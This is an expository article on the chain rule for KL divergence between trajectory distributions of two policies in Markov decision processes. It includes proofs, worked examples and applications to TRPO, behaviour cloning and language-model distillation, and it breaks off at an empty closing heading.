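# The chain rule for trajectory KL divergence in Markov decision processes

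## Background: decision processes, trajectories and KL divergence

The chain rule for trajectory KL divergence is an identity from probability theory that matters mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over many steps. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The chain rule links a comparison of the complete runs that two policies produce to a step-by-step comparison of their action choices.

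The identity concerns how far a policy moves from a baseline over a whole run after someone changes it, usually by training. The environment stays the same, so the new policy and the baseline can differ only in how they choose actions. Comparing them at a single choice is not enough, because a small change early on can lead to situations that the baseline rarely meets, where the two policies may disagree more or less.

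This matters for training language models. Murphy (2024) explains in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that training a model to maximize a reward can overfit it to the reward function, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to the one they started from. The survey contains two versions of the penalty. Both subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the two models, but one uses their next-token distributions at every token and the other uses their distributions over whole answers. The trajectory identity shows how the two penalties are related. It also applies outside text. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives it for controllers of linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the terms for the dynamics and the starting state cancel.

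### Decision processes and trajectories

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting in an environment one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution μ over states, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Most definitions also include a reward for each step. Rewards matter for finding a good policy but aren't needed to compare two policies.

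"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Murphy points out that one can always enlarge the state until it contains the entire past, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. For example, a card player who remembers every discard fits the model if the state includes the discards.

A stochastic policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of all states and actions in one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, ending with the state after the last action. The horizon T is the number of actions.

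A run unfolds in a fixed order. The starting state comes from μ, the first action from π, the next state from p, the next action from π again. Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the probability of the trajectory:

Pr(τ | π) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Take a run of two actions from a known starting state. If the policy gives those actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the transitions that follow have probabilities of 0.8 and 1, the run has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36. (Murphy's version of the formula has one more factor per step, for the reward. That factor belongs to the environment, like p, so leaving it out makes no difference to a comparison of policies in the same environment.)

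Only the π factors depend on the policy. Two policies have shared dynamics when μ and p are the same for both. Their trajectory distributions then differ only because their action probabilities differ. The policies can still visit very different states, because actions affect which states come next.

A language model fits the scheme well. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The state is the text so far, including the prompt; the action is the next token; and the transition appends that token to the text. Appending is deterministic, so every p factor equals 1. The model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so a state that held only the latest token would break the Markov property. Murphy notes that taking the whole text as the state restores it. For a given prompt, the probability of a trajectory is then the product of the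 token probabilities, which is how *Collab* (2025), a paper on generating text with several models at once, writes it.

Answers vary in length, but the horizon T is fixed. The usual solution is to add a terminal state that leads only back to itself, where a finished answer stays until step T. Both policies act the same way in that state, so these extra steps add nothing to the KL divergence between their trajectory distributions.

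*CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning for language models, describes a response-level process alongside the token-level one. In the response-level process, the state is the prompt, the action is the complete answer, and the horizon is 1. The token-level horizon may be several hundred, but the model and its distribution over answers are the same in both descriptions. Murphy's per-token penalty corresponds to the token-level process, and the whole-answer penalty corresponds to the response-level one.

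### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, gets its name from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. It measures how far a probability distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Outcomes with probability zero under P contribute nothing to the sum. For continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit used with base-2 logarithms.

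Suppose P is a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and Q is a fair coin. Heads contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.529 to the sum and tails contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.161. So KL(P‖Q) is about 0.368 nats.

For someone watching tosses without knowing which coin is in use, the log-ratio inside the sum, ln[P(x)/Q(x)], measures the evidence that outcome x gives for P over Q. Each head gives 0.588 nats of evidence for the bent coin, and each tail gives 1.609 nats against it. KL(P‖Q) is the expected evidence per toss when the bent coin is in use, which here is 0.368 nats. Evidence from independent tosses adds up. Ten tosses with nine heads and one tail give 3.68 nats, so they are about 40 times as likely under the bent coin as under the fair one.

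A single log-ratio can be negative, as it is for tails, but the average under P cannot. The reason is that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z. Summing over the outcomes that P allows,

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ Q(x) / P(x) ] ≤ Σ P(x) [ Q(x) / P(x) − 1 ] = Σ Q(x) − 1 ≤ 0.

Equality requires Q(x) = P(x) throughout, so KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, so it is not a distance. Swapping the coins gives KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. A fair coin lands tails half the time, and tails distinguishes the coins more strongly than heads does, so evidence builds up faster when the fair coin is in use. For policies the usual order is KL(π‖π₀), with the deviating policy π first and the baseline policy π₀ second. For whole runs, the order also determines which policy's states enter the average.

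The asymmetry is most extreme when one distribution excludes something. Replace the bent coin with one that always lands heads. Its divergence from the fair coin is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. In the other order the divergence is infinite, since the fair coin sometimes lands tails and one tail proves beyond doubt that the always-heads coin is not in use. In general KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome that has none under Q. (The technical name for the condition that rules this out is absolute continuity of P with respect to Q.)

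A policy π that drops some of the actions π₀ takes has a finite KL divergence from π₀, but one that adds an action π₀ never takes has an infinite divergence. Suppose π₀ chooses evenly among ten actions in some state. If π always takes the same one of them, its divergence from π₀ at that state is ln 10, about 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for any policy that keeps to those ten actions. If π instead takes an eleventh action, which π₀ never takes, with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is infinite. This is because the divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the actions π takes, and an infinite value makes the average infinite however small its probability. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their output layer gives every token a positive probability, though a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens can reintroduce zeros.

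### The two-variable chain rule

Runs consist of many random quantities, each depending on earlier ones. The tool for splitting a divergence between such sequences starts with just two variables, X and Y. Let P and Q be two joint distributions over the pair. Then

KL(P(X,Y)‖Q(X,Y)) = KL(P(X)‖Q(X)) + E over x from P of [ KL(P(Y | x)‖Q(Y | x)) ].

In words, the divergence of the pair equals the divergence of the first variable plus the expected divergence of the second variable given the first.

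The proof takes three steps. Any joint probability factors, so P(x,y) = P(x) P(y | x), and likewise for Q. The log-ratio of the pair therefore splits into a sum:

ln [ P(x,y) / Q(x,y) ] = ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ] + ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ]

We now average both sides over pairs (x, y) drawn from P. The left side becomes the joint divergence by definition. On the right, the first term averages to KL(P(X)‖Q(X)). Averaging the second term over y from P(y | x), with x fixed, gives KL(P(Y | x)‖Q(Y | x)), which we then average over x from P(x). If some event has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q, both sides are infinite, so the rule still holds.

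The last average is over x drawn from P, the first distribution, and Q(X) does not enter the second term. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020), a control-theory paper that uses the rule in one of its proofs, includes a subscript to show that the expectation is under the first distribution. The subscript is easy to omit, but averaging over the wrong distribution can change the answer.

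Two coin tosses show how much the choice of weighting matters. Let Q be two tosses of a fair coin. Under P, the first toss uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the second uses the same coin after heads and a fair coin after tails. The first toss contributes 0.368 nats to KL(P‖Q). The second contributes 0.368 nats after heads and nothing after tails, so its expected contribution under P is 0.9 × 0.368 ≈ 0.331 nats. The total is 0.699 nats, which matches a direct sum over the four possible outcomes. Weighting the second toss by Q, where heads comes up half the time, would give 0.368 + 0.184 = 0.552 nats. This is about a fifth too low because it gives too little weight to the branch where P and Q differ on the second toss.

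The proof does not require X to come first in time. Splitting off the second toss and then conditioning the first toss on it would change the two parts, but their total would still be 0.699. For a run of a decision process, forward in time is the natural order because the policy and the transition probabilities are already conditional distributions given the past. Applying the rule repeatedly in that order gives the trajectory identity.

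### Two inequalities

The data-processing inequality: if f is any function of the data, KL(P(f(X))‖Q(f(X))) ≤ KL(P(X)‖Q(X)).

Summarizing or discarding data can thus never make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the case of discarding a variable directly from the chain rule. The joint divergence equals the divergence of the variable one keeps plus an expected conditional divergence, which cannot be negative and is exactly the amount lost. For the two tosses above, the second toss alone has a divergence of 0.288 nats, so ignoring the first loses 0.411 nats.

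It follows that the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over final states, or over any score computed from the trajectory, is at most the divergence between their distributions over full trajectories. For a language model with a given prompt, the divergence over final token sequences equals the trajectory divergence, because the final sequence contains every earlier state and action. The divergence over printed text can be slightly smaller, because different token sequences sometimes spell the same text.

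Pinsker's inequality: for any event, the probabilities under P and under Q differ by at most √(KL(P‖Q)/2), with KL in nats.

For a single toss of the 90% coin against the fair one, the bound is 0.429 and the actual gap in the probability of heads is 0.4. If the KL divergence between two policies' trajectory distributions is 0.02 nats, the probability of any event in a run differs by at most 10 percentage points between the policies. At 2 nats or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

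## The decomposition and its proof

For two policies with shared dynamics, the identity is

trajectory KL(π‖π₀) = E over runs of π of [ Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ)‖π₀(· | sₜ)) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The left side is the KL divergence between distributions over complete runs. The right side is the sum of the per-step KLs at the states visited during a run of the deviating policy π, averaged over such runs.

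One way to prove the decomposition is to apply the two-variable chain rule to each draw in turn (the starting state, the first action, the next state and so on). Each draw adds one expected divergence. The starting state and the transitions add zero because their probabilities are the same under both policies, so only the action terms remain. A proof that works directly with the trajectory probabilities is just as short and shows where each assumption is used.

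### The proof line by line

Write down the probability of the same trajectory τ under each policy:

Pr(τ | π) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Pr(τ | π₀) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π₀(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Now divide the first by the second. Only trajectories that π can produce matter, and for those μ(s₀) and all the p factors are positive, so they cancel:

Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π₀) = ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

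If π ever takes an action that has zero probability under π₀, both sides of the identity are infinite. The proof uses shared dynamics only to cancel the ratios of transition probabilities. If the dynamics differ, these ratios stay in the formula, as in the general version in *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (Linzner and Koeppl, 2019).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-ratios, one per action:

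ln [ Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π₀) ] = Σₜ ln [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Next, we average both sides over trajectories drawn from π. The left side becomes the trajectory KL by definition. The right side becomes a sum of expectations, one per step, because expectation is linear even when the steps depend on each other. So we can deal with one step at a time.

Take step t and suppose the run is in state s. The action then comes from π(· | s), whatever happened earlier, so the expected log-ratio at this step is

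Σₐ π(a | s) ln [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ] = KL(π(· | s)‖π₀(· | s)).

That is the per-step KL at s. Averaging it over the states π reaches at step t and then summing over t completes the proof.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves the identity by the same route, but goes from log-ratios to KL divergences in a single line, which makes the conditioning on states easy to miss. That step works only because the actions come from π. If a third policy generated the runs, the inner average would no longer be a KL divergence and could be negative.

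### Three equivalent forms

The proof passes through one useful form of trajectory KL on the way to another, and regrouping the terms gives a third:

1. Expected sum of log-ratios: E over runs of π of [ Σₜ ln ( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]
2. Expected sum of per-step KLs: E over runs of π of [ Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ)‖π₀(· | sₜ)) ]
3. Sum over states: Σₛ N(s) × KL(π(· | s)‖π₀(· | s))

Here N(s) is the expected number of actions that π takes in state s during a run. To get the third form from the second, note that every visit to s adds the same amount, so we can count visits instead of going through the run in order. The N(s) add up to the horizon T. (This assumes that neither policy changes with time. If one does, the state has to include the step number.)

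The log-ratio form needs only the probabilities of the actions that π took, but its terms can be negative. The per-step form has no negative terms, but it needs the full action distributions at each visited state. The sum over states shows how much each state contributes to the divergence.

In some processes, no state can occur twice in a run. Lang and colleagues assume this by giving each step its own set of states, so N(s) is the probability of ever reaching s. States don't repeat in text generation either, because each token makes the text longer. Each partial answer therefore contributes to the trajectory KL divergence its probability under π times the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point.

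### The door example

The following process is small enough to work out by hand. A run starts at a door and lasts 11 steps. The first action is either to try the door or to leave it alone. A try succeeds with probability 0.8 and leads inside. After a failed try, or no try, the run continues outside. The door can be tried only on the first step, so the run stays inside or outside for the remaining ten steps. Inside, each action is either to press a button or not to press it. Outside, the two policies act identically.

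| State | Action | Probability under π₀ | Probability under π | Per-step KL (nats) | Expected visits under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | Try the door | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.614 | 1 |
| Inside | Press the button | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.758 | 4 |
| Outside | Any | Same as π | Same as π₀ | 0 | 6 |

The KL divergence at the door is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.614. Inside, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.758 at each step, or 17.578 over ten steps. Under π, a run gets inside with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. So

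trajectory KL = 1.614 + 0.4 × 17.578 ≈ 8.65 nats.

We can check this without the identity by going back to the definition of KL divergence and listing the runs. There are three kinds:

| Kind of run | Probability under π | Average log-ratio | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No try | 0.5 | −0.683 | −0.342 |
| Failed try | 0.1 | 3.912 | 0.391 |
| Successful try | 0.4 | 21.490 | 8.596 |

The contributions again add up to 8.65 nats. Every run in the first row has a log-ratio of ln(0.5/0.99), and every run in the second has ln(0.5/0.01). The third row covers 1,024 different sequences of presses and non-presses. Each press adds ln 9 to the log-ratio and each non-press subtracts ln 9, so a run with k presses has a log-ratio of ln 50 + (2k − 10) × ln 9. The average k under π is 9, so the average log-ratio in this row is 3.912 + 17.578 = 21.490.

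No single run has a log-ratio close to the average. Half of the runs have a negative log-ratio, so they are slightly more likely under π₀ than under π. Almost all of the trajectory KL comes from the 40% of runs that get inside.

The door's success probability cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm. A successful try is 50 times as likely under π as under π₀, and so is a failed one, because the probability of the outcome once the door is tried (0.8 for success, 0.2 for failure) is the same under both policies.

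### The environment still matters

Trajectory KL depends on the transition probabilities as well as the two policies. The transition probabilities cancel in the log-ratios, but they still determine how often π reaches each state, and so how much weight each state gets in the average.

Suppose the door sticks, so that a try succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8. The policies and the per-step KLs of 1.614 and 1.758 stay the same, but π now gets inside in only 5% of runs, so trajectory KL falls from 8.65 to 1.614 + 0.05 × 17.578 ≈ 2.49 nats. In general, if a try succeeds with probability q, trajectory KL is 1.614 + 8.789q, which ranges from 1.614 nats at q = 0 to 10.40 nats at q = 1.

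So the trajectory KL between the same two policies can differ from one environment to another, unless the per-step KL is equal in all states. In that case, the trajectory KL is T times the per-step KL, whichever states the trajectory visits.

### Why the equality is special to KL

The proof relies on the logarithm to turn a product of ratios into a sum. Most other measures of difference between distributions don't allow this step. One example is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For distances of this kind, *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves only that the per-step distances along runs of one policy give an upper bound on the distance between the trajectory distributions.

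The bound can be very loose. In the door example, the total variation distance between the action distributions is 0.49 at the door and 0.8 at each step inside, so the expected sum is 0.49 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.69. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, and the actual distance, calculated directly over all the runs, is 0.498. The gap arises because once a few button presses have made it clear which policy is acting, further presses hardly change the distance, but the sum still includes them in full. KL divergence has no upper limit, and each press adds as much expected evidence as the one before.

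### Continuous actions and the linear-Gaussian case

The proof carries over to continuous actions, with densities and integrals in place of probabilities and sums. Gaussian policies are the most common choice because their per-step KL has a closed form. Suppose that in state s, π draws its action from a normal distribution with mean m(s) and standard deviation σ, and π₀ uses m₀(s) and σ₀. Then

KL at s = ln(σ₀/σ) + [ σ² + (m(s) − m₀(s))² ] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

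When an action has several independent components, such as one force per joint, the total divergence is the sum of the components' divergences (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). If the two standard deviations are equal, the formula simplifies to the squared difference between the means, divided by 2σ₀².

The remaining step is to average over the states that π visits. This is easy if the system is linear too, meaning that the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the mean action is a linear function of the state. If the starting state is also fixed or Gaussian, the state at every step is Gaussian. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* gives the formulas for updating its mean and covariance from one step to the next. These determine the average squared difference between the mean actions, so there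 is no need to simulate any runs.

A cart on a rail has position s, measured from the center. A push of size a moves it to s + a + w, where w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 0.05. The baseline policy π₀ pushes at random, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The deviating policy π has the same variance, but its mean push is −0.5s, which moves the cart halfway back to the center. The per-step KL at position s is (0.5s)² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.5s², so its average at each step is half the expected squared position.

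The cart starts at s = 2, where the per-step KL is 2 nats. After one push by π, its position has mean 1 and variance 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so the expected squared position is 1.30 and the second step adds 0.65 nats. At the third step, the expected squared position is 0.25 × 1.30 + 0.30 = 0.625, which adds 0.31 nats. The trajectory KL for three actions is therefore about 2.96 nats. In longer runs, the contribution of each further step falls towards 0.2 nats rather than zero, because the noise keeps pushing the cart off center, where the two policies disagree. Larger disturbances would raise the total even if neither policy changed.

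*Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* also writes each per-step KL as the average of −ln π₀(a | s) over the actions of π, minus the entropy of π, which measures how spread out its actions are. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its covariance, which is the same in every state here, so only the first term needs averaging over states. The paper's main text omits this average from a formula for the sum of per-step KLs, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.

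The paper's method improves a controller while limiting the trajectory KL from an earlier policy. Because trajectory KL is a sum over steps, the method can turn this limit into an extra cost of −ln π₀(a | s) at each step. A standard algorithm for linear systems with quadratic costs can then find the new controller.

The chain rule can also apply within a single step. In *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026), the policy follows a random path of intermediate values, and the end of the path determines the action. The paper applies the two-variable chain rule to the path and its final action. The per-step KL is therefore at most the KL divergence between the path distributions of the policy and a reference process.

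### Where the identity comes from

The simplest case applies well beyond decision processes. If two quantities are independent under both P and Q, their joint KL divergence is the sum of their individual divergences, with no averaging over states. Soch (2020) gives a short derivation in *Proof: Additivity of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for independent distributions*. A decision process reduces to this case when neither policy depends on the state.

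The chain rule for Markov chains, in which each state depends on the one before and there are no actions, again includes an average over states. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) uses this version for chains that start in their stationary distributions, which stay the same from step to step. The divergence between two such chains over n transitions is the divergence between their starting distributions plus n times the divergence between their transition probabilities, averaged over the first chain's stationary distribution.

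In *Covariant Policy Search*, Bagnell and Schneider (2003) proposed an early way to measure policy change in reinforcement learning. They derived the distance between policies from the probability distributions over whole paths that the policies produce.

Emanuel Todorov's work introduced sums of per-step KL divergences to control theory. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) traces this class of problems to a paper he published in 2006. In these problems, the controller directly chooses the distribution of the next state. The cost at each step is a state-dependent term plus the KL divergence between the chosen distribution and the one the system would follow without control.

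Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, added up these costs over a run and showed that the total control cost is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled trajectory distributions. By their account, Todorov had found a KL divergence in the Bellman equation, which relates the best achievable cost at one step to that at the next, and their contribution was to find one in the cost of the whole run. This gives the best trajectory distribution in closed form, as the uncontrolled probability of each trajectory multiplied by e raised to minus its total state cost, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The same chain rule applies in this setting, but the transition terms don't cancel because the controller chooses the transitions.

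The version with separate actions and shared dynamics appears in later work on robots and simulated bodies. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* credits the linear-Gaussian case to a 2014 paper by Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) derive the per-step penalty from a penalty on trajectory KL. Their baseline is a learned policy that captures movements common to many tasks. Most of their policies can use the full history of the run rather than just the current state, and the proof also covers this case, with the history in place of sₜ.

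*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines trajectory KL as the expected sum of per-step KLs rather than deriving the identity. When the dynamics are shared, this sum equals the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions. The paper uses it to measure how well a program can learn to imitate an expert from N recorded runs. For finite processes with S states and A actions, it proves that the trajectory KL of the expert from the imitator is, with high probability, at most of order S × A × T / N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

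Lang and colleagues state the identity as a lemma in their work on training language models for multi-turn conversations. The state is the dialogue so far, the action is the model's complete reply, and the transition adds the user's response. The probabilities of the user's responses are unknown, but they are the same for the trained model and the reference model, so they cancel. The training objective rewards conversations that people prefer and penalizes trajectory KL from the reference model. By the lemma, this penalty becomes a sum of per-turn KLs, so the algorithm can improve the model's replies state by state. The lemma also applies to a single answer in the token-level process.

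They also use the sum over states to prove that their problem has only one solution, an equilibrium policy that does at least as well as any other when people compare the resulting conversations, after allowing for the penalty. Their algorithm produces a sequence of policies, and they show that the trajectory KL of any equilibrium from these policies shrinks to zero. Every state that the equilibrium can reach has a positive weight in the sum, so the per-step KL must shrink to zero in each of them. If there were two equilibria, the sequence would have to approach both, so they must be identical in every state they can reach.

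## Which policy's states are counted

Swapping the two policies in a trajectory KL reverses every per-step KL, and it also changes whose runs the average covers. The proof in the previous section works just as well with the roles exchanged, and gives

KL(π₀‖π) = E over runs of π₀ of [ Σₜ KL(π₀(· | sₜ)‖π(· | sₜ)) ].

The two changes occur together because each per-step KL is an average of log-ratios over the first policy's actions, and those same actions lead to the states where the policies are compared next.

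### The door example in both orders

At the door, the KL divergence of π₀'s actions from π's is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.637 nats. Inside, it is 1.758 nats per step, the same as in the other order, because the two policies' probabilities there mirror each other (0.1 and 0.9 against 0.9 and 0.1). But π₀ gets inside in only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% of runs. So

KL(π₀‖π) = 0.637 + 0.008 × 17.578 ≈ 0.78 nats,

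which is about an eleventh of the 8.65 nats in the usual order. Someone watching π₀ would mostly see it leave the door alone and then act outside exactly as π does. That is weak evidence about which policy is running.

We can also mix the two orders by averaging the per-step KLs of π from π₀ over the states that π₀ visits. This gives 1.614 + 0.008 × 17.578 ≈ 1.76 nats. The table has all four combinations.

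| Per-step KL | Whose visits | Door (nats) | Inside (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π₀) | π | 1.614 | 7.031 | 8.65 |
| KL(π₀‖π) | π₀ | 0.637 | 0.141 | 0.78 |
| KL(π‖π₀) | π₀ | 1.614 | 0.141 | 1.76 |
| KL(π₀‖π) | π | 0.637 | 7.031 | 7.67 |

Only the totals of 8.65 and 0.78 are trajectory KLs. In this example, the direction of the per-step KL affects only the door column. Which policy's visits are counted affects only the inside column, which accounts for most of the difference.

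The mixed total of 1.76 leaves out most of the deviation. π gets inside 50 times as often as π₀ does, so everything π does inside counts for a fiftieth of what it should. If further training raises π's probability of pressing the button from 0.9 to 0.99, the trajectory KL rises by 1.87 nats, but the mixed total rises by only 0.04. A developer who watched only the mixed total would hardly notice the change.

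The mixed total can also be too large. If π₀ is the policy under study and π is the baseline, the trajectory KL is 0.78 nats but the mixed total is 7.67 nats, because the baseline spends much of its time in states that the policy under study avoids.

The mixed total is a KL divergence between augmented trajectories, not between ordinary runs of the two policies in either order. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, define an augmented trajectory as a run of one policy in which each state is also labeled with an action drawn from a second policy but not carried out. Here, both sets of runs follow π₀, with labels drawn from π in one set and from π₀ in the other. Both sets reach the same states equally often, so the states contribute nothing to the divergence and the labels contribute exactly 1.76 nats. This total leaves out the effect of π's actions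 on which states π reaches next.

Sriraman and colleagues also prove that the distance between two policies' trajectory distributions is at most a constant times the distance between the augmented ones. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1 and is small whenever the KL divergence is. So a mixed total very close to zero does mean that the two policies' runs are nearly alike, but when the policies differ more, the total is a poor measure of how much.

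### Averaging over the baseline's states

Many methods average over the baseline's states because those states are already available. One example is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through a series of limited updates. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from a theory that requires a limit on the per-step KL at every state. This creates far too many constraints when the state space is large, so TRPO instead limits the average KL(old‖new) over the states that the old policy visits, with later visits discounted. The paper describes this as a heuristic, and in its experiments the average limit performed about as well as the limit at every state.

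With the old policy as π₀ and the new one as π, this is the pairing that gave 0.78 nats. The old policy's states are the obvious choice because TRPO gathers its data by running the old policy, and the new policy doesn't exist until the update is finished.

Papers differ in the order of the KL's arguments. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) keeps TRPO's constraint as it is and derives a performance guarantee from it. But Li, Clavette and He (2021), in *An Analytical Update Rule for General Policy Optimization*, write the usual average as KL(new‖old) over the old policy's states, which is the mixed pairing, and use it in their own error bound too. They want an average because the largest per-step KL over all states can be enormous even when two policies agree almost everywhere.

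The choice of which policy's states to count makes little difference for a single small update. Suppose one update to π₀ in the door example raises the probability of trying the door from 0.01 to 0.011 and the probability of pressing the button from 0.1 to 0.11. The trajectory KL of the new policy from the old one is about 0.0001 nats. The mixed total is 4% lower, and TRPO's average, without discounting, is 7% lower. Many such updates can still add up to a large change, and then the totals differ widely, as they do for π and π₀. Limiting each update therefore doesn't remove the need to measure the final policy against the original one.

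Behaviour cloning goes further and uses no runs except old ones. It trains a policy to imitate an expert from recordings, usually by maximizing the probability that the clone gives to the expert's recorded actions. To see what this has to do with trajectory KL, put the expert first and split the log-ratio:

KL(expert‖clone) = E over expert runs of [ Σₜ ln expert(aₜ | sₜ) ] − E over expert runs of [ Σₜ ln clone(aₜ | sₜ) ].

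The first term doesn't depend on the clone, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average log-probability that the clone assigns to the expert's actions in the expert's states. The recordings contain both the states and the actions, so the developer doesn't need new runs, further access to the expert, or the expert's probabilities.

The recordings contain little about states that the expert rarely visits. For finite processes, the clone in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* takes action a in state s with probability (N(s,a) + 1) / (N(s) + A), where N counts occurrences in the recordings and A is the number of actions. Adding 1 to each count keeps every probability above zero, so the divergence from the expert stays finite. In a state missing from the recordings, all counts are zero and the clone chooses uniformly at random. This adds little to KL(expert‖clone) because the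 expert is seldom in that state, but the clone may be there often.

The door example is an extreme case of this if π₀ is the expert and π is a bad clone. About eight in a thousand recorded expert runs would get inside. The clone's divergence in the cloning order is only 0.78 nats, but the clone gets inside in 40% of its own runs, and once inside it presses the button nine times as often as the expert would.

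This weakness shrinks as the divergence decreases. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(expert‖clone) is small, the clone's probability of visiting unfamiliar states can exceed the expert's by only a small amount. At 0.78 nats, the upper bound on this gap is 62 percentage points. The actual gap in the probability of getting inside is 39 points.

The standard theory used to be that a clone's errors compound, so its loss of reward grows as the square of the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues cite Foster and colleagues, who later showed that cloning with the log-probability loss needs a number of recordings that doesn't depend explicitly on the horizon, provided the total reward stays bounded and the clone can represent the expert's policy. Under those conditions, averaging over the expert's states is good enough, and no method that queries the expert during training does better in the worst case.

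Sriraman and colleagues instead model an expert that makes mistakes. Noise replaces each of the expert's actions with probability η, and the learner wants to match the expert without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number of runs it needs can grow like (1/(1 − η))^(T + 2). For η = 5%, that factor is about 190 at a horizon of 100 and about 32,000 at a horizon of 200. Intuitively, a run of T actions is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^T, so recordings of a long task seldom follow the correct path to the end. A learner that makes its own runs and asks the noisy expert for an action in each state can stay on that path, and the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with T.

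The paper's experiments support this, but only under some conditions. A small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The expert made an error at each token with probability 0.2 and produced random tokens after its first error. Neither behaviour cloning nor standard methods in which the learner samples its own text learned anything from more than a million interactions. Training on the learner's own text worked only when the learner always wrote its most probable token, which kept its own random errors out of the runs. When the expert made no errors, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

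### Averaging over the new policy's own states

Distillation uses a strong language model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The state is the text so far, usually called a prefix. Traditionally, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them, which is behaviour cloning with the teacher as the expert. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for each prefix in them.

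If the student is π and the teacher is π₀, the standard objective for on-policy distillation is KL(π‖π₀), with states weighted by how often the student visits them. According to *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026), fixed prefixes make training stable, but a student in use has to continue from its own text, including mistakes that no teacher-written answer contains. For example, a student that often makes a particular mistake in the fourth line of a proof needs correction on the fifth line it writes after that mistake.

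Averaging the per-state KL over the states the policy itself visits, then summing over steps, gives the trajectory KL for the behavior users will see. But each update to the policy changes which states it visits, so the average has to be estimated again from new runs.

A further drawback, which *O²PD* (2026) points out, is that the student's prefixes are unfamiliar to the teacher. The paper tests how they affect the teacher's accuracy. The student was the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and the teacher was the 4-billion-parameter version. Working alone on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the student solved 73.8% and the teacher 85.8%. When the teacher had to continue an answer that the student had started, its accuracy fell, and it fell further the longer the student's part was. The chain rule holds regardless of how good the teacher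 is, but the per-step KL late in a student's answer measures divergence from a teacher that is less accurate than it is when working alone.

### Direction and visits as separate choices

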